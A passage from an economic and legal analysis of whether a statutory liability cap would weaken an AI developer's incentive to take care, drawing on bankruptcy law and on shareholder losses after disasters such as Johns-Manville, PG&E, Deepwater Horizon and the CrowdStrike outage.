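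A statutory cap doesn't subsidize care the way insolvency does. As Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain, spending on care reduces what a bankrupt company has left to pay, but it doesn't lower a limit set by law. If the cap is 20 and Merrow can pay it, Merrow owes 20 however much it has spent on safety.

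## What happens to a company's value in bankruptcy, and who loses it

Bankruptcy law largely determines whether victims can collect damages from a company's future profits, which the Merrow model assumed they could. A bankrupt company's business often continues, and someone still owns its future profits, whereas the argument that a liability cap matters little is based on counting bankruptcy as one way of losing franchise value.

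### Who gets paid in Chapter 11

Large American companies that cannot pay their debts usually file for reorganization under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. The filing halts lawsuits and debt collection, and the managers keep running the business while they negotiate a plan to divide its value. Creditors vote on the plan in classes, and a judge must approve it. The main alternative is liquidation under Chapter 7, which usually means closing the business and selling its assets.

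Lenders with a claim on particular assets collect first, up to the value of those assets. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy and a few favoured debts, such as recent wages and some taxes. Accident victims normally rank below all of these, alongside suppliers and other unsecured creditors, and they share what remains in proportion to their claims. Shareholders come last. Under the absolute priority rule, if a class of unsecured creditors votes against a bankruptcy plan, a judge can generally impose it on them only if shareholders get nothing until those creditors have been paid in full.

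A bank can protect itself by demanding collateral or refusing to lend. Schwarcz points out in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* that accident victims never chose to become creditors and can do neither. Che and Spier (2008) show in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* that owners can borrow against a company's assets to keep those assets from victims.

Suppose Tarn Chemicals, whose shares are worth $200 billion, causes $1,000 billion of harm. It already owes $20 billion in secured loans and $10 billion in unpaid bills. If its customers stay, the business is worth $230 billion, enough to cover those debts and leave $200 billion. If it closes, its plants, inventory and cash fetch at most their recorded value of $50 billion. Ignoring legal costs, the claimants would receive the following amounts.

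| $ billion | Business continues | Business closes |
|---|---|---|
| Value to divide | 230 | 50 |
| Secured lenders (claim of 20) | 20 | 20 |
| Suppliers (claim of 10) | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Victims (claim of 1,000) | 207.9 | 29.7 |
| Old shareholders | 0 | 0 |

The old shareholders lose their $200 billion whether the business closes or continues. The victims get seven times as much if it continues, because they then own its future profits, usually through shares in the reorganized company.

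If the business continues, a $20 billion cap leaves shareholders with the same $180 billion as before. Without the cap, almost all of that would have gone to victims. If the business closes, the cap saves shareholders nothing, because the old debts and the capped damages together use up the whole $50 billion.

### Johns-Manville: the victims take over

Johns-Manville was the leading American producer of asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral whose dust causes cancer and lung disease. It filed for Chapter 11 in August 1982, when it faced more than 17,000 lawsuits and expected to owe over $1 billion. Under its reorganization plan, Manville set up a trust to compensate victims, and the court directed all present and future health claims to the trust instead of the company.

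According to *Findley v. Blinken* (1990), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court, S.D. New York, the trust received about $1.06 billion in cash and insurance money, bonds paying $1.8 billion in instalments until 2014, and stock that would amount to 80 percent of the company. From 1992 it could also claim a fifth of Manville's profits for as long as victims needed the money. That left at most 20 percent of the stock for everybody else. Some old shareholders objected that the plan was not "fair and equitable", but Judge Whitman Knapp of the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, rejected their appeal in *In Re Johns-Manville Corp* (1987). The plan took effect in October 1988, six years after the filing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988).

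Victims now owned most of a working company, but it was worth far less than their claims. By March 1990 the trust had received more than 150,000 claims, 50 percent more than the highest forecast. It had settled about 22,000 at an average of $42,000, and that spring it ran out of money for current payments. Manville agreed to contribute about $520 million more over seven years, but the trust remained short of money. The consumer website Drugwatch says the trust was paying 5.1 percent of a claim's value in 2025. According to the law firm Motley Rice, it has paid over $5 billion to more than a million people, or around $5,000 each.

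Manville's business recovered, and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway later bought it, according to Columbia CaseWorks' *How did Johns Manville's asbestos woes give birth to a turnaround?* But most of its franchise value had passed from its shareholders to others. A low cap on asbestos damages would have left the shareholders with much more of that value, and the victims would have received even less.

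### PG&E: the shareholders keep a quarter

The California utility PG&E filed for Chapter 11 in January 2019 after wildfires linked to its power lines. Two investment firms that owned its shares helped write the reorganization plan, which took effect in July 2020. The PG&E Fire Victim Trust received $6.75 billion in cash, part of it deferred, and 477 million shares, or 24.6 percent of the company, according to its *Schedule 13D* (2020).

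Unlike many bankrupt companies, PG&E did not cancel its old shares. PG&E (2020) reported about 530 million of them as of March, which made up 27 percent of the company once the plan took effect. Apart from the trust's stake, the remaining 48 percent went mostly to investors who had put in new money. The PG&E Fire Victim Trust (2021) recorded its PG&E shares at a cost of $4.31 billion, or about $9 each. At that price, the old shareholders' stake was worth $4.8 billion. Their shares had traded at around $70 before the fires of October 2017, so they lost most of their money but not all of it.

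The lenders did much better. In a filing as it left bankruptcy, PG&E (2020) reported that it had restored $9.575 billion of its old unsecured notes on their original terms and exchanged others for new bonds.

Victims bore much of the remaining risk. Their settlement was supposed to be worth $13.5 billion, but half of that depended on PG&E's share price. In 2021, when the shares were trading at around $10, the news report *After years of deadly fires PG&E again vows to do better* said the price had to reach about $14 for the settlement to be worth $13.5 billion. The Fire Victim Trust sold its last shares in December 2023. By then it had awarded more than $19 billion, according to its *About The Trust*, and by September 2024 it had raised its payments to 70 percent of each award. The unpaid 30 percent comes to almost $6 billion, more than the old shareholders' stake was worth when the plan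 took effect.

Under strict priority, the shareholders would have kept nothing, because the victims were not paid in full. The rule did not protect the victims here because they had voted for the plan before anyone knew what their claims would total. They also had reason to hurry, since California had offered PG&E access to a new fund for future wildfire claims provided it left bankruptcy by the end of June 2020. Shareholders can therefore expect to lose somewhat less than the whole company even when damages exceed its value.

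PG&E is also an extreme case of a business that survives the disasters it causes. Most of its customers had no other company to buy electricity from. PG&E's latest annual report (2026) gives the market value of its shares as $37 billion. In the Merrow model's terms, φ was low and most of the shareholders' loss came from damages, so a low cap on wildfire damages would have prevented most of it.

### TEPCO: unlimited liability and a state rescue

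In Japan, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and the law sets no limit on the amount. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) became liable on these terms when three reactors melted down at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Its shares fell from over ¥2,000 to under ¥200 in three months.

TEPCO never went bankrupt. The government created a fund that advances it the money to compensate victims, which TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities repay over several decades. In 2012 the fund bought ¥1 trillion of new shares, which gave it just over half of the votes. One reason for avoiding bankruptcy was that Japanese law ranked TEPCO's bondholders ahead of the victims, who might have received little. Instead, victims have received more than ¥10 trillion, the bondholders got their money back, and the old shareholders kept a diluted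 stake in a company that should have been worth nothing to them.

TEPCO's liability was unlimited in law, but in practice the state decided how much of the bill shareholders would pay and when. Shareholders still lost about nine-tenths of their money, only partly because of damages. TEPCO also lost the wrecked reactors and had to shut down its other nuclear plants, so a liability cap could have prevented only part of the loss.

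### Asbestos defendants in distress

Three famous cases can't show what usually happens to companies with huge legal bills. *Thriving in the midst of financial distress* (Taillard, 2008) looks at 270 listed companies that faced asbestos lawsuits after two Supreme Court rulings, in 1997 and 1999, threw out attempts to settle the claims together. Two-thirds of the companies reported no cost after insurance. Only 15 got into financial distress, which Taillard defines as losing their usual sources of outside money and having to restructure their finances because of the lawsuits.

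Shares in these 15 companies fell by an average of 72 percent in the year the trouble began. Many recovered, and by the time the companies had dealt with their claims, shareholders who held on had done about as well, on average, as investors in the same industries. But shareholders lost nearly everything in a third of the Chapter 11 cases. Four of the six companies with the best returns had put only the unit with the asbestos claims into bankruptcy.

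The businesses themselves survived well. Profit margins dipped, then recovered within about two years. For the 11 companies where Taillard could measure it, distress reduced the value of the whole business by a median of 3.3 percent relative to its industry, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This figure excludes damages and professional fees to isolate the harm done by the distress itself. Damages averaged $1.6 billion for companies that used Chapter 11.

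This is good evidence that a huge legal bill need not destroy a sound business, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a disaster caused by a company's current products. Taillard chose asbestos because the lawsuits mostly concerned work that had ended more than 20 years earlier, so customers had no new reason to leave. One of the 15 companies, the packaging firm Crown, Cork and Seal, faced lawsuits because it had owned a small insulation business for three months in the 1960s. Taillard left out the original asbestos producers, such as Manville, because lawsuits had damaged their operations as well as their finances. An AI developer would probably face lawsuits over the kind of model it still sells, so it would resemble Manville more than Crown.

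### Raising money against future profits

A company that owes more than it has in the bank can still pay by borrowing or selling new shares. Atkinson (2023) explains in *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure* that this gives new investors part of the company's future profits in return for cash today. The market value of the company's existing shares is a rough limit on how much it can raise this way.

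Government officials often judge what a company can pay by its cash rather than the value of its shares. In 2005 the chipmaker Hynix pleaded guilty to fixing prices, and the sentencing guidelines pointed to a fine of between $268 million and $537 million. Prosecutors settled for $185 million, spread over five years without interest, on the grounds that Hynix could not pay more and survive. Hynix had $1.66 billion in debt due within a year and only about $900 million in cash and short-term investments. But its shares were worth $2.16 billion and it was making a profit, so Atkinson sees no reason why it could not have borrowed the difference.

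Hynix was not unusual. In federal sentencing data for 2002 to 2020, Atkinson finds that officials reduced the fines of about a fifth of solvent companies and just over half of distressed ones, citing inability to pay. Atkinson could find market values for 14 of the listed companies that got reductions, and none of them was fined more than 31 percent of its value. Such leniency works like an informal cap set near a company's liquid assets. But these fines were owed to the government, and victims suing for their own losses may be less lenient.

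Investors can have good reasons to refuse. Suppose Merrow, which is worth $500 billion, must pay $100 billion in damages now. It has $20 billion in cash, so it needs to raise $80 billion. If this is the only claim and no customers leave, Merrow will be worth $480 billion after it raises the money and pays the damages. New shareholders would therefore ask for a sixth of the company for their $80 billion, and the old shareholders would keep $400 billion.

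Now suppose a second lawsuit, for $900 billion, is still undecided. If Merrow loses it, the victims will take the whole company, including the new investors' share. With an even chance of losing, investors would want a third of the company for the same $80 billion. With a five in six chance, they would need all of it to break even, and if the chance were any higher, they would refuse to invest on any terms. Merrow would then have to file for bankruptcy over a bill that is a fifth of its value.

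Taillard found that asbestos defendants could hardly sell bonds or shares while the final cost of the lawsuits was unknown, and many banks grew unwilling to extend their loans. Filing for Chapter 11 solved this problem because it froze the claims, and a bank's new loan would typically rank ahead of them. All the companies that put their whole business into bankruptcy got new loans, and those that put in only part of it renewed their bank credit. So a sudden bill can push a valuable company into bankruptcy, but investors can still finance it there.

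### When the value is in software and people

A lender can seize a power station and sell its electricity, but it is harder to lend against a business whose value lies in its staff's knowledge, because staff can resign. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore made this point in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994). If a business needs a particular person, that person can threaten to leave unless the lenders accept less than they are owed. Lenders foresee this, so they lend less than the business is worth.

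Technology companies have a further difficulty because much of their staff's pay is in shares. If bankruptcy wipes out the shareholders, those shares become worthless just when the company most needs its staff to stay. The new owners can issue new shares, but a rival can offer its own, perhaps in the same week. The company keeps its software, patents and trained AI models, but these may lose value quickly without the people who know how to improve them.

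A business built on people can survive bankruptcy. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed in September 2008, the British bank Barclays bought its main North American business within a week and took on about 10,000 of its staff. Speed probably mattered, and a business that comes with an unlimited claim for damages may be harder to sell quickly. Chapter 11 helps by letting a company sell a business free of most old claims and pay the victims from the proceeds.

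If staff left, shareholders could lose more than victims could collect. Suppose a claim for $1,000 billion drives Merrow into bankruptcy and so many people resign that the business is worth only $100 billion to its new owners. The old shareholders lose $500 billion, the victims get $100 billion, and the other $400 billion disappears. With a cap of $20 billion, the shareholders would keep $480 billion and the victims would get $20 billion. The cap removes 96 percent of the shareholders' loss, just as it did when victims could collect everything the shareholders lost.

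Both sides could do better than bankruptcy in this example. If the shareholders offered $200 billion to settle, the victims would get twice as much as they could hope for in court and the shareholders would keep $300 billion. Well-advised shareholders would expect such a deal beforehand, so uncapped liability would deter them less than the prospect of losing $500 billion would. As with PG&E, the shareholders have leverage because the victims fear a worse outcome.

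### The executives who make the decisions

Executives, rather than shareholders, usually decide how much a company spends on safety. They may lose much less than shareholders in a bankruptcy, or may have taken their money out years earlier.

In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann examined the pay of the top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns, another investment bank that collapsed in 2008. From 2000 to 2008, the Bear Stearns group received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman group about $1 billion. Each group received more than its shares had been worth at the start of the period, so the executives made a net gain even though their remaining shares became almost worthless.

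*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), by the economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, provides contrary evidence from nearly 100 American banks. The banks' chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and lost an average of around $30 million each. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better than others, and by some measures did worse.

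The two studies are compatible, because an executive can make a fortune over eight years and still lose much of it in the ninth. How careful executives are depends on what they still have to lose, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz show that this was often a lot. But it did not make their banks safer, perhaps because the executives did not see the danger or because their shareholders also wanted the risks. This counts against the argument that a liability cap matters little when a developer could lose its whole business.

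Executives can also lose their jobs. In about half of the distressed companies Taillard studied, the board replaced the management when the trouble began. Suppose Merrow's chief executive owns $100 million of its shares and expects to earn another $50 million by staying in the job. An accident does $1,000 billion of harm, no customers leave, and the board dismisses the chief executive whether or not there is a cap. Without a cap, the chief executive loses the full $150 million. With a cap of $20 billion, the shares fall by 4 percent, so the chief executive loses $54 million, including the $50 million from the job. The cap removes 64 percent of the chief executive's loss, compared with 96 percent of the shareholders' loss.

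If the chief executive had already sold three-quarters of the shares, the loss would be $75 million without the cap and $51 million with it, so the cap would remove only 32 percent. Early sales therefore make a cap matter less to the people in charge, but they do so by making the company's survival matter less too. The same is true of engineers and other staff who sell shares early, which some AI companies have allowed. In principle, buyers who knew that the staff would become less careful would pay less for the shares, and the sellers would bear the cost. But outsiders rarely know enough about a company's safety to adjust the price this way.

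### Investors who own a little of everything

Much of the stock market belongs to pension funds and index funds that hold shares in thousands of companies. One company's ruin hardly affects such a fund, but the fund still prefers a precaution that saves more on average than it costs, as do the owners in the Merrow model. Owners with everything in one company might be more careful, because they would lose it all if the company failed.

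Diversified investors also own the company's rivals. Suppose an accident costs Merrow half of its franchise, or $240 billion, and competitors pick up customers worth $150 billion. A fund that owns the same fraction of every developer loses only its share of the $90 billion difference. Damages don't return to the fund in this way unless the victims are companies it also owns.

A cap therefore matters more to such a fund. In the earlier example with a harm of $1,000 billion, Merrow's shareholders lost $500 billion without a cap and $260 billion with one. After counting the rivals' gain, diversified shareholders as a group would lose $350 billion without a cap and $110 billion with one. The cap reduces their loss by 69 percent, compared with 48 percent for Merrow's shareholders.

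Two effects work in the opposite direction. If the public turned against the whole industry, Merrow's rivals would lose customers too, and the fund would lose more than it lost on Merrow alone. A large enough disaster would also damage many other companies in the fund's portfolio, such as airlines and insurers, whatever happened to Merrow. A fund that took this seriously would want more care than Merrow's other shareholders do, and a cap on Merrow's liability would not change the fund's losses on other companies. But a fund with a few percent of the votes has little influence over safety spending, and every other investor would share the benefits of its using that influence.

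### Expected rescue

A rescue affects how careful a company is only if the company expects it beforehand. If owners believe the government will pay whatever they can't, they will act as though the law capped their liability at the money they have. A government may have good reasons to step in, such as maintaining Tokyo's electricity supply or preventing a run on other banks.

A statutory cap might change very little if the owners expected a government rescue, but only if they were almost certain of it. Suppose Merrow has an accident that does $1,000 billion of harm, and no customers leave. Its owners see a three in four chance that the government would pay everything above $20 billion and leave them in control. Their expected loss in an accident is then $140 billion, and a statutory cap of $20 billion would remove 86 percent of it. They would have to put the chance of a rescue at about 96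 percent before the cap removed only half of their expected loss.

Whether a government rescue weakens the incentive to be careful depends on who gets rescued. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it protected policyholders and lenders but took a stake of almost 80 percent, and shareholders lost nearly everything. A rescue on those terms leaves owners with most of their reason to be careful, but a lender who expects the government to repay a loan has no reason to ask how safely the borrower runs its business.

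## Whether disasters that harm strangers destroy the business

A $20 billion liability cap made little difference to Merrow's owners only if the accident by itself would destroy about nine-tenths of the company's franchise value. Nobody can observe that fraction, φ, directly, but economists have used the share prices of companies that leaked gas, spilled oil or cheated customers to estimate how much such companies lose beyond what the law makes them pay.

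### From a falling share price to φ

An event study measures how much a piece of news changes a company's market value. Share prices move every day for other reasons, so economists first use earlier prices, often about a year of them, to estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return.

Here β measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and α is their average daily gain or loss when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return less the expected one. Suppose one of Tarn Chemicals' plants explodes and Tarn's shares fall by 6.2 percent on a day when the market falls by 1 percent. If β is 1.2 and α is zero, the shares would have fallen by 1.2 percent anyway. The abnormal return is −5 percent, a loss of $10 billion from Tarn's $200 billion market value.

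The next step is to subtract the cost of fines, damages, clean-up and wrecked property. If that comes to $8 billion, the remaining $2 billion is the reputational penalty, the value Tarn loses because customers, suppliers, lenders or staff deal with it on worse terms. Tarn's franchise value is $180 billion, so φ is about 1 percent.

Subtracting legal costs from the fall in a company's market value gives an imprecise measure of lost reputation. Investors guess at the legal costs within days, while the courts may take years to settle them. If investors guess too high, the excess is counted as lost reputation. If they suspected trouble before the news came out, the measured fall is too small. An angry regulator can also destroy franchise value by withdrawing a licence, and researchers may count that loss as a legal cost. Some of these errors cancel out across hundreds of cases, but an estimate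 from a single disaster is rough.

### Cheated customers and injured strangers

Companies that cheat the people they deal with lose far more than they pay in fines. In 1993, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud. When the press first reported a fraud against private parties, the company's shares lost an average of $60.8 million in value, according to a summary by the University of Washington. Fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for 5.5 percent of the loss, or about $3 million. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

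The pattern is similar when the victims are investors. *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, covers all 585 companies that US securities regulators pursued for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2002. Their legal penalties averaged $23.5 million, and the reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times as large.

For pollution, by contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss came from damaged reputation. The following figures come from the asset manager Mirova's summary of the same name. The sample contains 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69 percent when a newspaper first reported an allegation and by 1.58 percent when it first reported formal charges. Where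 the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26 percent of the company's market value, while the shares in those cases fell by 0.62 percent.

Those last two figures probably arose because some cases first reached the newspaper as settlements, when investors may already have feared something worse. Taken literally, the figures would mean that polluting improved a company's reputation. Without the settlement cases, reputation accounts for about a fifth of the fall in share value, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A fifth of a 1.69 percent fall would be about a third of one percent of the company's value. The losses rose with the size of the eventual fine or damages but did not vary with the type of harm.

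*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of this research, explains why pollution and fraud differ. It gives the hypothetical example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and harms fishermen downstream. The fishermen buy nothing from the company, and the metal parts its customers buy are as good as before. A cheated customer, by contrast, stops buying out of self-interest, as do others who fear being cheated next.

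Lott and colleagues list several reasons other researchers have suggested for why customers might react anyway. Some customers care about the environment and may join a boycott. A town may refuse to let a known polluter build there. A company that falsifies its pollution records may also be careless about its products. The last reason seems the most relevant to an AI developer. If a model helped someone attack a power grid, a bank that used the same model might wonder what else its developer had failed to test.

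Researchers have since checked the result with newer data and in another country. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original findings and then looked at more recent violations. Share prices fell less than before, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant. In the American studies, news of an offence and its penalty tends to come out in pieces. Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, addressed this weakness by studying British financial regulators, which usually announced both at once. They found reputational losses nearly nine times as large as the fines when a firm had harmed its customers or investors, and none when it had harmed third parties.

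Flammer (2013), sometimes cited against the other studies, conflicts with them less than it seems to. Using environmental news about US listed companies from 1980 to 2009, Flammer found that shares fell significantly when a company behaved irresponsibly, and argued that outside pressure on polluters had grown dramatically over the period. Karpoff and his co-authors also found that shares fell, but they asked how much of the fall remained after subtracting legal penalties. A fall in share price alone could be due entirely to expected fines.

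Larger accidents are a better guide to catastrophes than ordinary pollution cases are. The median fine in the 1999 sample was $600,000, and few customers would change supplier over that. If such cases were a good guide, φ would be close to zero and a low cap would remove nearly all of an owner's loss.

### Chemical explosions

*How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) covers 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. Half killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic substances. The companies lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value over the two days after the accident.

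*How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010), an article for a general audience, reports that each death or serious injury cost shareholders another $164 million. A toxic release cost them about $1 billion, roughly as much as six deaths or serious injuries. The difference widened over time, and six months later, companies whose accidents had released toxic substances had lost about 12 percent more than the others.

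These figures include expected legal costs, so they set only a loose upper limit on the losses from damaged reputation. The slow fall after toxic releases also seems to reflect rising expected legal costs more than departing customers. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard suggest that investors take time to learn the legal consequences of pollution, whereas customers leaving over a leak would probably do so while it was still in the news.

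The worst chemical disaster happened in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Union Carbide's abnormal loss in the first month was about 30 percent, compared with about 12 percent for Exxon after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Even with the expected damages included, Union Carbide's loss was far below nine-tenths of its value. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989 and stayed in business until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001.

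### Three Mile Island

General Public Utilities (GPU), which owned the Three Mile Island plant, came close to ruin. In May 1979 its chairman, William Kuhns, said it faced insolvency unless it got new bank credit and a rate increase within weeks (NZPA-Reuter, *N-plant firm near bankruptcy*). Two years later it was still on the brink of insolvency and had no money for the $600 million clean-up, according to GAO's *Greater Commitment Needed To Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island* (1981).

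Yet GPU had almost no franchise value to lose. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that GPU's shares had sold for about $20 before the accident (GAO 1980). Their book value at the end of 1978 was $19.19. State regulators set a utility's prices to give it little more than a fair return on what it has invested, so investors have little reason to pay more than book value. GPU's 61.3 million shares were worth about $1.2 billion in total before the accident.

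Its customers, like TEPCO's in 2011, had nowhere else to go. GPU lost money in other ways:

- The wrecked reactor had cost $742 million and had been in commercial service for only three months.
- Replacement electricity cost $233 million in the first year, and regulators at first let GPU recover only a small part of this from customers.
- New Jersey and Pennsylvania stopped GPU from charging customers for either of the plant's two reactors, so it lost the return on more than $1 billion of investment.
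- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the undamaged reactor closed while it let other reactors of the same design restart.

By mid-1980 GPU had stopped paying dividends. It hoped to pay about $1 a share each year from 1982 to 1984, a little over half of what it had paid before. GAO estimated that investors would demand a return of 19 percent for holding GPU's shares in 1980, falling to 13 percent by 1984. Discounting the hoped-for dividends at those rates, and assuming slow growth afterwards, gives a value of about $6.50 a share in mid-1980. On this estimate, shareholders had lost about two-thirds of their money, or some $800 million.

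A liability cap could hardly have mattered to GPU's shareholders, whose loss was more than ten times the $71 million that insurers spent on the public's claims. This is the best case for the argument that caps are nearly irrelevant, and it matches what Chief Justice Burger had predicted a year earlier in *Duke Power*. But GPU lost its own reactor, and an AI developer might not suffer that kind of loss. Regulators also added to the damage, partly because they had unusual control over the company's income. A software company that sets its own prices has less to fear from such regulators.

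### Deepwater Horizon and the $75 million cap

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. BP's shares in New York fell from $60.48 at the close on the day of the explosion to $27.02 at the close on June 25, cutting the company's market value from about $189 billion to $85 billion.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 appeared to protect BP from most claims. It capped the damages owed by a company responsible for a spill from an offshore rig at $75 million. The cap covered lost income, damaged property, harm to wildlife and beaches, and governments' lost taxes. It did not cover clean-up costs, criminal fines or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, and other laws governed claims for deaths and injuries. The cap also did not apply if the company or one of its contractors had been grossly negligent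 or had broken a federal safety rule.

| Cost to BP | Did the cap apply? | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Response and clean-up | No | $14 billion |
| Clean Water Act penalty | No | $5.5 billion |
| Criminal fines and related payments | No | $4 billion |
| Harm to natural resources | Yes | $8.1 billion |
| Economic losses of states and local governments | Yes | $5.9 billion |
| Economic losses of businesses and individuals | Yes | More than $10 billion |

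BP told the court in October 2010 that it would not rely on the cap. It said it wanted to pay all legitimate claims and denied gross negligence, though a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found it grossly negligent in 2014. BP probably had little to gain by insisting on the cap, because a single safety violation would have removed it. BP was also under heavy political pressure. In June 2010 it had agreed with the White House to set aside $20 billion for claims, and some senators wanted to raise the cap retroactively to $10 billion. BP was among the largest oil producers in the Gulf and needed the government's permission to drill there.

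This last point supports the case for near-irrelevance in a way that share prices alone would not show. A company whose future profits depend on the government's goodwill may choose to pay damages above a cap to protect those profits. But the cap was also weak. If it had held and BP had used it, BP would have saved more than $24 billion of a total it put at $61.6 billion in July 2016. Few companies would give up that much for goodwill if the law clearly let them keep it.

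BP's loss beyond its legal and clean-up costs can be measured against its franchise value, which was about $87 billion just before the explosion, given net book assets of about $102 billion at the end of 2009. The share price's low point in June 2010 is a poor basis for estimating φ because investors feared unlimited legal bills and possible bankruptcy. By the end of 2010 the well was sealed and the shares had recovered to $44.17, which left BP worth about $51 billion less than before the explosion.

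In July 2016, BP estimated its total costs at $44 billion after tax. Subtracting them leaves $7 billion, or 8 percent of the franchise. But investors in 2010 could not know that total. BP had recorded only about $28 billion after tax by then, and subtracting that instead leaves $23 billion, or 26 percent. The US stock market had also risen by about 4 percent since April, which adds $8 billion to BP's abnormal loss. On these figures, φ was between 0.08 and 0.36, and the upper end may include fear of legal penalties that BP had not yet recorded.

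Sales at BP's petrol stations are consistent with a fairly small reputational loss. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that BP stations sold only about 4 percent less fuel during the Deepwater Horizon spill, even though drivers could easily switch to a competitor.

For Merrow, a $20 billion cap would remove 61 percent of the owners' loss from a $1,000 billion accident if φ is 0.36, and 88 percent if φ is 0.08.

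### CrowdStrike's outage

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, has assets closer to those of an AI developer. Before its accident, it was worth about $83 billion but had net book assets of only about $2.5 billion. On July 19, 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

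Most of the direct victims were CrowdStrike's own customers, so the research on fraud would suggest a large reputational penalty. At first investors expected one. The closing share price fell from $343.05 the day before the outage to $217.89 on August 2. That took about $30 billion off the company's value, although technology shares in general were falling too. The loss was more than five times Parametrix's estimate of the harm, and far more than anybody expected CrowdStrike to pay in damages.

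CrowdStrike's contracts limited what customers could claim. Delta Air Lines said the outage had cost it $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, at most 2 percent of that. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, which contractual limits often don't cover.

CrowdStrike kept about 97 percent of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the quarter after the outage, nearly the same as before. It reported $34 million in outage-related costs for that quarter and gave many customers extra products or more time on their contracts. The shares ended 2024 at $342.16, almost the same price as before the outage, though the market had risen by about 6 percent in the meantime. They reached new highs in 2025.

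So φ was close to zero, even though CrowdStrike had harmed its own customers. Replacing security software on thousands of computers takes months and creates new risks, and one bad update didn't make CrowdStrike's product worse than its rivals' at stopping hackers. Customers leave when they expect to do better elsewhere, and being harmed once doesn't always give them reason to expect that.

Deterrence depends on the loss that managers expect beforehand. A manager who remembers August 2024 may think that an accident could cost a third of the company's value, while one who looks at the whole share price chart will see that shareholders who held on lost very little. CrowdStrike's contracts had removed most of the legal risk. CrowdStrike could have paid the full $5.4 billion by selling about 7 percent of the company, so without those contracts its owners would have had a strong reason to test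 updates more carefully.

### When the whole industry pays

An accident can also lower the value of companies that had nothing to do with it. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf for every company, not only BP, until October 2010. *Stock Market Reactions to Industrial Disasters* (2018), an undergraduate thesis on 58 explosions at American chemical plants, found that competitors' shares also fell on average, though in some circumstances competitors gained more from the accident than they lost.

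A lawsuit against one company can also harm others. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* argues that outsiders learn something from such a suit about companies that use similar production methods. Those companies also expect more lawsuits themselves, so they may pollute less.

The evidence from Three Mile Island is mixed. Hill and Schneeweis (1983), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices*, found that utilities with nuclear plants did worse after the accident than those without. But *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident* found no abnormal returns after adjusting for a shift in how risky the shares were. If investors had come to see utility shares as riskier, though, that shift was one of the accident's effects. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* treats the accident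 as one company's misfortune, with little effect on a diversified investor.

An accident can pull down share prices across the company's whole industry. Studies that compare the company's shares with an index of that industry will then understate φ, because the comparison removes the part of the loss that the industry shared.

They also weaken the incentive to be careful, as Trout warned. If an accident costs Merrow half its franchise, or $240 billion, and costs three rivals $120 billion each, Merrow's owners bear only $240 billion of the industry's $600 billion loss. Liability doesn't make them bear the rest, with or without a cap, because courts rarely let competitors recover profits they lost when the public turned against their industry. American nuclear utilities tried to deal with this problem themselves. Within a year of Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power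 Operations, which inspects its members' plants and presses the weaker ones to improve.

Merrow may lose less business after causing a disaster if people blame AI in general rather than Merrow, unless the public reaction is severe. Customers who think Merrow was unusually careless can move to a rival, but those who think every developer's models are equally dangerous gain nothing by moving. In that case, the main risk to Merrow is that customers will stop using AI or that the government will restrict it.

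### What lawsuits reveal

So far φ has been a fixed number that a cap doesn't change. Roy Shapira, a legal scholar, gives a reason to doubt this in *Law and Reputation* (2020). When something goes wrong, the public sees the harm but usually can't tell whether the company was unlucky, careless or dishonest. The company's reputation depends on the answer, and Shapira argues that much of the answer comes from the legal system. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal emails and make managers testify under oath. Journalists use these records, which are more reliable than anonymous tips and safer to quote.

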